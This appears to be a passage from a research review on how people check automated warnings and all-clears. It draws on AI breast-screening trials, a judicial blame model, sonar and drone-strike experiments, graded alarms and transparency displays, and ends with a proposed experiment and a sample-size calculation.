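Checking the all-clears took far more time per cancer found than checking the alerts. Reading each normal-tagged examination once, at the average of 39 seconds, would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers. Reading the examinations with alerts, at the median of 99 seconds, would take about 61 hours, or 18 minutes for each of the 204 cancers. The average for alerts was probably longer than the median, but even at three times the median, the reading time per cancer would be less than an hour. This matches the earlier calculation for rare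 hazards, in which checking a warning was worth much more than checking an all-clear.

Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Compared with radiologists without AI support, those with it would still have found 16.7% more cancers, instead of 17.6% more, and would have recalled 15% fewer women. However, the count of 20 leaves out any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed, and some of these will come to light only in the next two or three years.

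An AI system can miss many rare hazards and still have a high negative predictive value (NPV), the share of its all-clears that are correct. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a system that checked 346 chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. It missed one of the four cases, yet its NPV was 99.7%.

### When radiologists and the AI disagree

Radiologists may slow down because they disagree with the AI, whether it gives a warning or an all-clear. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* covers software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. In one study it reviews, false alarms lengthened the median reading time by 1 minute 14 seconds, and misses by 1 minute 5 seconds. That study took the radiologist's report as the truth, so a "false" message was essentially one that the radiologist disagreed with.

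Radiologists who read brain scans remotely gave similar answers in a survey. According to *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 51% of the 65 respondents trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only 3% trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. They complained mostly about false alarms, which only 18.5% considered acceptably rare. About a third thought the time lost to false alarms outweighed the system's benefits.

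Distrust of AI warnings can persist even when the warnings are good. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, studied 54,991 women in Sweden. Two radiologists and an AI system read each woman's mammograms. If any of the three flagged an examination, it went to a consensus discussion on whether to recall the woman.

| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found |
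|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 |

The radiologists recalled women about three times as often when only a colleague had flagged them as when only the AI had. Yet the AI's lone flags led to the detection of about twice as many cancers. A stricter standard for recalling women after an AI flag would explain why a larger share of those recalled had cancer, but not why more cancers were found in total, since recalling fewer women can only reduce that number.

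AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' view that this behaviour may weaken the benefits of AI in screening. The trial cannot show how many cancers the discussions wrongly dismissed, because women who were not recalled had no further tests. It also compares warnings from two sources, not warnings with all-clears. The procedure sent all flagged examinations, and only those, to a discussion, so warnings were bound to get more scrutiny.

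### When the computer marks nothing

An AI system that marks suspicious spots on an image implicitly gives the rest an all-clear. Alberdi and colleagues studied an older program of this kind for mammograms and found that it reduced errors for some radiologists on some cases and increased them for others. They suggest several ways the absence of a mark could lead a radiologist to miss a cancer.

A radiologist might search the unmarked areas less thoroughly. They might also notice a slightly suspicious spot, wait to see whether the computer marks it, and let it pass when it doesn't, even though they would have recalled the woman if working alone. In the second case the radiologist has examined the spot, but the missing mark makes them require more evidence before recalling her.

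False alarms can also cause misses. Radiologists like to work out why the computer has marked a spot, so many false marks leave them less time to search elsewhere. Alberdi and colleagues point out that this can happen without excessive trust in the computer. Radiologists in their study made errors linked to the program even though they said they distrusted it.

Eye tracking can detect such shifts within a single image. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* describes a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, in which radiologists with AI support looked longer at the areas that contained lesions and looked at less of the breast overall. Their accuracy improved, so this did no harm on balance, but they could still overlook a cancer the AI has not marked. Total reading time could stay the same during such a shift, so one could go unnoticed in the chest X-ray times.

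### The cost of overruling a recommendation

A person may follow a warning because they fear being blamed for ignoring it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, build a mathematical model of this fear. Their main example is a judge who must detain or release a defendant after an algorithm has recommended one or the other. Each has information the other lacks. For instance, the judge can hear the defendant answer questions, while the algorithm can use records of many past cases.

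Let c₁ be the cost of jailing a defendant who would have caused no trouble, and c₂ the cost of releasing one who commits a crime or fails to appear. Without any fear of blame, the judge should detain a defendant when the chance of trouble is above c₁/(c₁ + c₂). The model then adds a personal penalty for a judge who overrules the algorithm and turns out to be wrong. The penalty is D₂ for a wrongful release against advice to detain, and D₁ for a wrongful detention against advice to release. The judge's break-even probability becomes:

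after advice to detain: c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + D₂)

after advice to release: (c₁ + D₁) / (c₁ + c₂ + D₁)

Suppose a wrongful detention does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful release does 4, so a judge who faces no penalties will detain anyone whose chance of causing trouble is above 20%. If the penalty D₂ is 5, the judge's threshold falls to 10% after advice to detain. A judge who puts the chance at 15%, having already taken the algorithm's advice into account, will then detain a defendant who should be released. If D₁ is 1, the threshold rises to 33% after advice to release, and the judge will release some people who should be detained.

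McLaughlin and Spiess prove that increasing the penalties never makes the judge follow the recommendation less often, and never improves the decisions. If the penalties are large enough, giving a recommendation can be worse than giving none, because the judge stops using information that only the judge has.

In the model, blame also affects scrutiny. The penalty applies only to mistakes, so a judge who could find out the truth would lose nothing by overruling the algorithm. But the penalty may make a less certain check pointless. Suppose that the chance of trouble is 40% after advice to detain, and that an extra interview would point the right way 80% of the time. A reassuring interview would lower the chance to about 14%. A judge with a break-even probability of 20% would then release the defendant. A judge whose fear of the penalty lowers that threshold to 10% would detain the defendant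 whatever the interview showed, and so has no reason to hold it.

The model also shows why researchers cannot infer from override rates which message judges examine more carefully. In McLaughlin and Spiess's simplest example, the judge and the algorithm each see a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the defendant causes trouble if the two scores add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends detention when its score is above one half. With the costs above and no penalties, a judge who makes the best possible decisions would overrule 10% of recommendations to detain and 40% of recommendations to release. The judge considers both equally carefully, and the rates differ only because a wrongful release has a higher cost. Adding the penalty of 5 would cut the override rate for detention recommendations to 5%.

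The fear of blame is an assumption of the model, but McLaughlin and Spiess cite research that makes it more plausible. Albright (2023) isolated the effect of algorithmic recommendations on real bail decisions and found that the recommendations changed how judges weighed risks. In a laboratory experiment, Green and Chen (2021) found that risk scores can make people too sensitive to risk at the expense of other considerations. Both results concern how people weigh a risk, not how thoroughly they check a score's accuracy.

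McLaughlin and Spiess expect doctors to also be reluctant to overrule an algorithm, since a doctor could get in trouble for skipping a test it recommended. If the Swedish radiologists felt this pressure, it was weak, because they dismissed 95% of the examinations that only the AI had flagged. Deciding as a group may have helped, since no single radiologist would have to take the blame for a missed cancer.

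### Mines and drone strikes

Navies use software to find mines in sonar images, and usually set it to give many false alarms so that it misses few mines. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested how such settings affect people. Seventy students looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. In some blocks of trials, software drew a box around anything it classified as a mine, so the absence of a box implied an all-clear.

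Each student used the software at two settings, for 100 images each:

| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Misses | 11 | 5 |
| PPV | 87% | 79% |
| NPV | 80% | 88% |
| Students' accuracy | 81% | 82% |

The software was right 83% of the time at both settings. The researchers told half the students which setting was in use and what share of mine-free images would produce a false alarm.

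Neither the setting nor telling students about it affected response times. Students who had not been told became readier to report a mine when the software gave more warnings, which is the opposite of the cry wolf effect. They got no feedback during these trials, so they had little chance to discover that a warning was false, and even at the worse setting almost four in five warnings were correct. Students who knew the setting hardly changed their behaviour, and they trusted the software more.

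Using the software did not make the students more accurate. They were right 84% of the time in their second block without it, slightly more often than with it. They would have done about as well by following every message without looking at the image.

Knocton and colleagues grouped response times by whether the image contained a mine, not by whether it had a box. The two groupings differ whenever the software was wrong, so we can't tell from the times whether students examined images with a box more carefully than images without one.

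In a drone strike, acting on a false warning can be as deadly as missing a real enemy. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on the decision to strike, one with 135 students and one with 423 people online. Participants saw eight aerial photographs in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

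The robot's opinions were random. It disagreed with participants half the time, and they changed their answers in 58% of those cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. In the first experiment, 72% of initial answers were correct, but accuracy fell to 54% when the robot disagreed. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the final decision was theirs.

Holbrook and colleagues report that people who first answered "ally" were less likely to change their minds than people who first answered "enemy". This is close to a comparison of danger warnings with all-clears, because the robot was warning of danger when it disagreed with "ally" and giving an all-clear when it disagreed with "enemy". The statistical models also include cases where the robot agreed, but people changed their answers in at most about 2% of those, so the difference probably comes almost entirely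 from the disagreements.

On that reading, people accepted the all-clear more readily than the warning. In both experiments, the odds of changing an answer were about 1.6 times as high for people who had first answered "enemy". If 60% of people gave in to a warning, for example, about 71% would give in to an all-clear. For the decision to fire, the odds of departing from the first answer were more than twice as high for those who had first answered "enemy".

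People hesitated over the all-clear in the armour task, where a false one could get them injured, but here they resisted the warning, where a false one could lead them to kill civilians. Both results fit the idea that people are warier of whichever message would do more harm if it were wrong. But the researchers had told participants that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so people may have been reacting to the difference between killing someone and failing to prevent a death.

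The result does not show that people checked the warning more carefully. Participants could not see the symbol again, so they could only search their memories, and someone who disliked the idea of firing could reject the robot's warning without even trying to remember. Participants also had no commander to answer to. A real operator who might be blamed for letting an enemy escape could find the warning much harder to reject.

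## How should alerts be designed so that the right message gets checked?

The right message to check is the one where checking saves the most. In breast screening this is the danger warning, while in the armour task it was the all-clear. Designers can influence what people check by moving the warning threshold, showing more information about each message, or making some checks compulsory.

### Moving the threshold

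Lowering the alert threshold replaces misses with false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe cite air traffic control systems in which well over half of the conflict alarms may be false.

The best threshold depends on whether people will check the warnings. Take the earlier example in which 100 of 10,000 cases are hazardous, protection costs 10 and an unprotected hazard costs 500. Signal detection theory predicts how the errors change if the threshold moves and the sensor stays the same:

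| | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected | 99% | 95% | 83% |
| False alarms | 1,660 | 495 | 99 |
| Misses | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| PPV | 6% | 16% | 46% |
| Avoidable loss if people follow every message | 17,090 | 7,400 | 9,200 |
| Avoidable loss if people check every warning, at a cost of 1 each | 2,250 | 3,040 | 8,400 |

If people follow every message, the middle threshold is the best of the three. If they check every warning and the checks are perfect, the low threshold is best, because checking warnings removes false alarms but not misses.

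The low threshold is dangerous if it leads people to ignore warnings altogether, because they would then lose 49,000 whatever the threshold. Students in a study by Manzey and colleagues ignored most warnings with a PPV of 10% once they had a third task to do. A low threshold therefore suits places where checks are quick and people have time for them.

Raising the threshold can sometimes do less harm than expected. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, cites an experiment by Merkel and Wiczorek (2012) in which a higher threshold made people comply with more warnings without changing the overall number of misses. The system presumably missed more hazards, but people ignored fewer of the ones it detected.

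### Graded warnings

A likelihood alarm gives different warnings for weak and strong evidence, such as a yellow light for a possible hazard and a red light for a probable one, while an on-off alarm gives the same warning for both.

Wiczorek and Manzey compared the two kinds of alarm with people who were also working on another task. The on-off alarm's warnings were correct 43% of the time, and people responded to about 70% of them. With the likelihood alarm, people responded to 99% of the red warnings, which were correct 88% of the time, and to 31% of the yellow ones, which were correct 29% of the time. They also trusted the likelihood alarm more and did better at both tasks with it.

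Some participants could check the raw data. This option improved their responses to both the on-off alarm and the graded alarm, but it hurt their other work only when they had the on-off alarm. Participants did best when they had graded warnings and could check the data.

In a follow-up, Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether a third colour would help. The 44 students could not check anything. Each alarm gave 68 warnings per 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty:

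| Alarm | Warning | PPV | Warnings given | Warnings acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Two colours | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| Two colours | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Three colours | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| Three colours | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| Three colours | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with three colours and the most with the on-off alarm. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs, and the number of misses did not differ significantly.

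Since the students had no other evidence, these figures give a rough estimate of their errors. With the on-off alarm, they would have repaired about 22 good containers and ignored about 13 faulty ones. With two colours, they would have repaired about 10 and ignored about 12, and with three colours, about 9 of each. The study had only about 15 students per alarm, so it could have failed to detect a modest fall in misses.

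Students treated the yellow warnings in the three-colour version almost like a green light, so they may have reduced it to an on-off alarm with a higher threshold. The benefit may therefore have come from the higher threshold rather than the third colour. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest testing an on-off alarm set at that threshold.

A yellow light can also lead people to ignore real hazards. In the two-colour version, about half of the faulty containers that the alarm detected got a yellow warning, and students ignored most of these warnings. That was sensible because they lost two points for either a miss or an unnecessary repair. If the penalty for a miss had been ten times the penalty for an unnecessary repair, the break-even probability would have been about 9%, and students should have acted on every yellow warning in both versions. Designers therefore need to know how harmful each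 kind of mistake is before they choose the colours.

Grading warnings can direct checks to where they help most. In the three-colour version, under the students' scoring, a perfect check would have saved an average of one point on an amber warning, compared with 0.36 on a yellow and 0.24 on a red.

Other results are less favourable. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found that likelihood alarms had no advantage over on-off alarms when checking the raw data became more demanding. Schuler cites an early experiment by Sorkin and colleagues (1988), in which likelihood alarms helped only when the other task was difficult. That experiment had six participants, though they completed about 8,000 trials.

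### Telling people how often each message is right

Designers can instead tell people how often alarms are correct (PPV) and how often all-clears are correct (NPV). In one experiment, 60 people did a tracking task while an imperfect detector helped them look for threats. The researchers told one group these predictive values, another the overall share of correct messages, and a third the shares of threats the detector caught and safe cases it correctly cleared. The first two groups relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than the third.

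Hit rates are less useful than predictive values because people have to work out the predictive values themselves, which even experts find hard. In a study Schuler describes, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 physicians to calculate the chance of disease after a positive test. The physicians got it right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients. A display could also use counts, reporting for example that 95 of the last 590 warnings were real and that five of the last 9,410 all-clears were wrong.

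People who get feedback may learn much of this for themselves. In Schuler's experiment, participants who received such information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those who did not. Schuler also cites Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), who gave some people false statements about the reliability of a 75% accurate aid and found no effect on compliance or reliance. Providing predictive values should matter more where people rarely find out whether a message was right, as with many all-clears.

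Stating how confident the system is does not always help. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) found that showing the reasoning behind advice helped people accept and reject it more accurately in a task with uninhabited vehicles, but showing the system's confidence did not.

Predictive values also have to reflect how common hazards are where people use the system. The middle-threshold system in the rare-hazard example has a PPV of 16%, but it would have a PPV of 68% where 10% of cases are hazardous. A figure from the manufacturer's tests could therefore badly mislead people in a building where hazards are rarer than they were in the tests.

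### Showing the evidence

Easy access to raw data has strong support, since it almost removed the cry wolf effect in Manzey and colleagues' experiments. But it also means people must first decide whether to look.

Researchers disagree about whether extra information slows people down. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which greater transparency made decisions faster and more accurate, and made people depend more on the automation. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that in most studies transparency reduced decision time or left it unchanged. In the armour task, however, people were slowest when they could inspect the seven thermal images.

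The form of the information may explain part of this disagreement. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had 142 students choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. One group saw only the basic data, a second also saw bar graphs of the system's scores for each vehicle, and a third saw graphs that also showed how the system had reached those scores.

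Students took an average of 14.2 seconds to make a correct decision with the basic data and 17.8 seconds with graphs. With the more detailed graphs, they rated their workload lower and took less time than with the simpler ones (15.7 seconds compared with 19.9). The detailed graphs used simple symbols to show which factors the system had counted, so students may have worked out more quickly where a score came from.

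Each student completed half the missions with a recommendation from the system and half without one. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time. The graphs contained an error in 35% of missions, but only half of these errors were large enough to make the system recommend the wrong vehicle. After each choice, students who had graphs also judged whether the information was accurate.

Students judged this correctly 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% of the time with one (p = .04). Gegoff and colleagues think this suggests that people examine information more closely when they have no recommendation. The difference is small, at less than one mission in 60. But without recommendations, students also reported a higher workload when they had graphs than when they did not, which fits this explanation.

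Closer examination did not lead to better choices. Students chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with recommendations and 85% without, and they chose faster with recommendations. The graphs improved accuracy only when paired with a recommendation, although a direct test did not show that the benefit depended on the recommendation (p = .28). Removing advice to encourage scrutiny could therefore do more harm than good. The students were choosing vehicles, not responding to hazards, so the experiment does not show whether removing advice would affect warnings and all-clears differently.

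### Adjusting the evidence to the person

The Purdue engineers tried to show people more evidence only when it was likely to help. Their software used the model of trust and workload to estimate a person's state from their responses. It then chose how transparent the robot should be at the next building by finding the level a with the highest value of:

Σ b(s) × Q(s, a)

Here b(s) is the estimated probability that the person is in state s, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the engineers' model predicts for using level a in state s. The sum covers all four combinations of high or low trust and workload. Rewards at later buildings count for less than immediate ones.

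In 2019, Akash and colleagues tested two such policies. One penalised low trust and high workload equally and did not account for whether decisions were correct. The other added a penalty of 25 for wearing protective gear needlessly and 250 for getting injured. When a person probably trusted the robot, the second policy showed more evidence with an all-clear, to help them notice a danger the robot had missed, and less with a danger warning. It therefore directed scrutiny to the all-clear, which was riskier to follow blindly.

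The three policies of 2020 worked with a single trade-off:

reward = −ζ × (search and injury time) − (1 − ζ) × (response time)

The engineers set the weight ζ to 0.50, 0.91 or 0.95, so one second of searching or recovering from an injury counted as much as one, about ten, or 19 seconds of deciding. At 0.50, the policy never showed the thermal images, because they slowed people down too much. At the higher values, it showed them when the person very probably trusted the robot.

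| Policy | Tested against | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, trust and workload only | A randomly chosen level, always in the first mission (81 people) | Fastest responses, fewer injuries, no significant change in correct decisions |
| 2019, errors also penalised | Same | Fewest injuries, responses faster than the baseline, no significant change in correct decisions |
| 2020, ζ = 0.50 | Fixed high transparency (100 people) | Faster responses, worse decision score |
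| 2020, ζ = 0.95 | Same | Closer to fixed high transparency on both measures |
| 2020, ζ = 0.91 | Fixed medium and fixed high transparency (97 people) | Better decision score than fixed medium, but slower |

Both of the 2019 policies also shortened the missions overall, though practice may have helped. In 2020, Akash and colleagues randomised the order of the missions and found that fixed high transparency gave the best decision scores but the slowest responses. All three policies fell between fixed high and fixed low transparency on both measures. A designer can therefore use ζ to trade accuracy for speed, but adapting to the person did not give both the best decision scores and the fastest responses.

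The decision score adds up search and injury time, so someone can get a better score while making fewer correct decisions. Someone who wore heavy armour at every building would average seven seconds per building and be right half the time, compared with eight seconds and 70% for someone who always followed the robot. A policy could therefore improve the score just by making people more cautious.

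The experiments also lacked a group that saw the same mixture of transparency levels in random order. Without one, it is unclear whether estimating trust and workload helped, or whether any mixture of high and low transparency would have given results between those of the two levels used alone. The engineers built their model from missions with fixed transparency, so it does not account for how people react when the display keeps changing.

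### Requiring a check

A simpler option is to require a check after only one of the two messages, much as the London Fire Brigade does with many automatic alarms. Designers can choose which one by comparing the value of checking each message. In the armour task, a perfect check that took two seconds would have been worth requiring only after "safe". In the rare-hazard example with the middle threshold, a check costing 1 should be required only after a warning.

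If the hazard could strike during the check, people should protect themselves first. People may also get so used to a compulsory check that they open an image and close it without looking. A question about the evidence is harder to ignore than a button. The students in Gegoff and colleagues' study had to judge the accuracy of the information after every choice. This may have helped them notice so many errors, but there was no comparison group that saw the same graphs without the question.

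If all-clears are exempt from compulsory checks, missed hazards stay hidden. Checking a random sample of all-clears can reveal them, but the sample must be large when misses are rare. In the rare-hazard example, one all-clear in 1,882 is wrong, so a team would have to check about 5,600 all-clears for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

### A test that a team could run

A team could find out which message its users check by running an experiment with true warnings, false warnings, correct all-clears and false all-clears. For example, half of the cases could be hazardous, and both messages could be right 80% of the time. The all-clear should be visible so that the team can time responses to it. Participants should see no other evidence before the message, because what they had already noticed would change how useful it is to check.

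The team could then change only the cost of protection:

| | Cheap protection | Expensive protection |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of protection | 10 points | 20 points |
| Cost of an unprotected hazard | 30 points | 30 points |
| Break-even probability | 33% | 67% |
| Value of checking a danger warning | 2 points | 4 points |
| Value of checking an all-clear | 4 points | 2 points |

If a perfect recheck uses three points, it is worthwhile only after an all-clear when protection takes few points, and only after a warning when protection takes many. People who weigh these points should switch which message they recheck between the two versions. People who recheck warnings because they sound alarming, or all-clears because they hate missing a hazard, should favour the same message in both.

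For each decision, the team should record how long the person took to respond, whether they opened the evidence and for how long, and whether they overrode the message. Comparing overrides of wrong messages with overrides of correct ones would show whether the extra time and rechecks helped.

The experiment needs many decisions. To tell a recheck rate of p₁ from one of p₂, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of finding one that isn't there, the number needed for each message is:

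n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 40% and 50%, this gives about 385 decisions per message. The formula assumes that decisions are independent, but some people recheck nearly everything and others almost nothing. To correct for this, the team should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions each person makes about a message and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same person. With 20 decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the team needs about 1,117 decisions per message, or 56 people. If the same people respond to both messages, the team may need fewer, because differences between people partly cancel out.

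Comparing how people handle misses and false alarms takes even more data. One message in five is wrong, so collecting 385 misses would require 1,925 all-clears, and more if the same people make repeated decisions.
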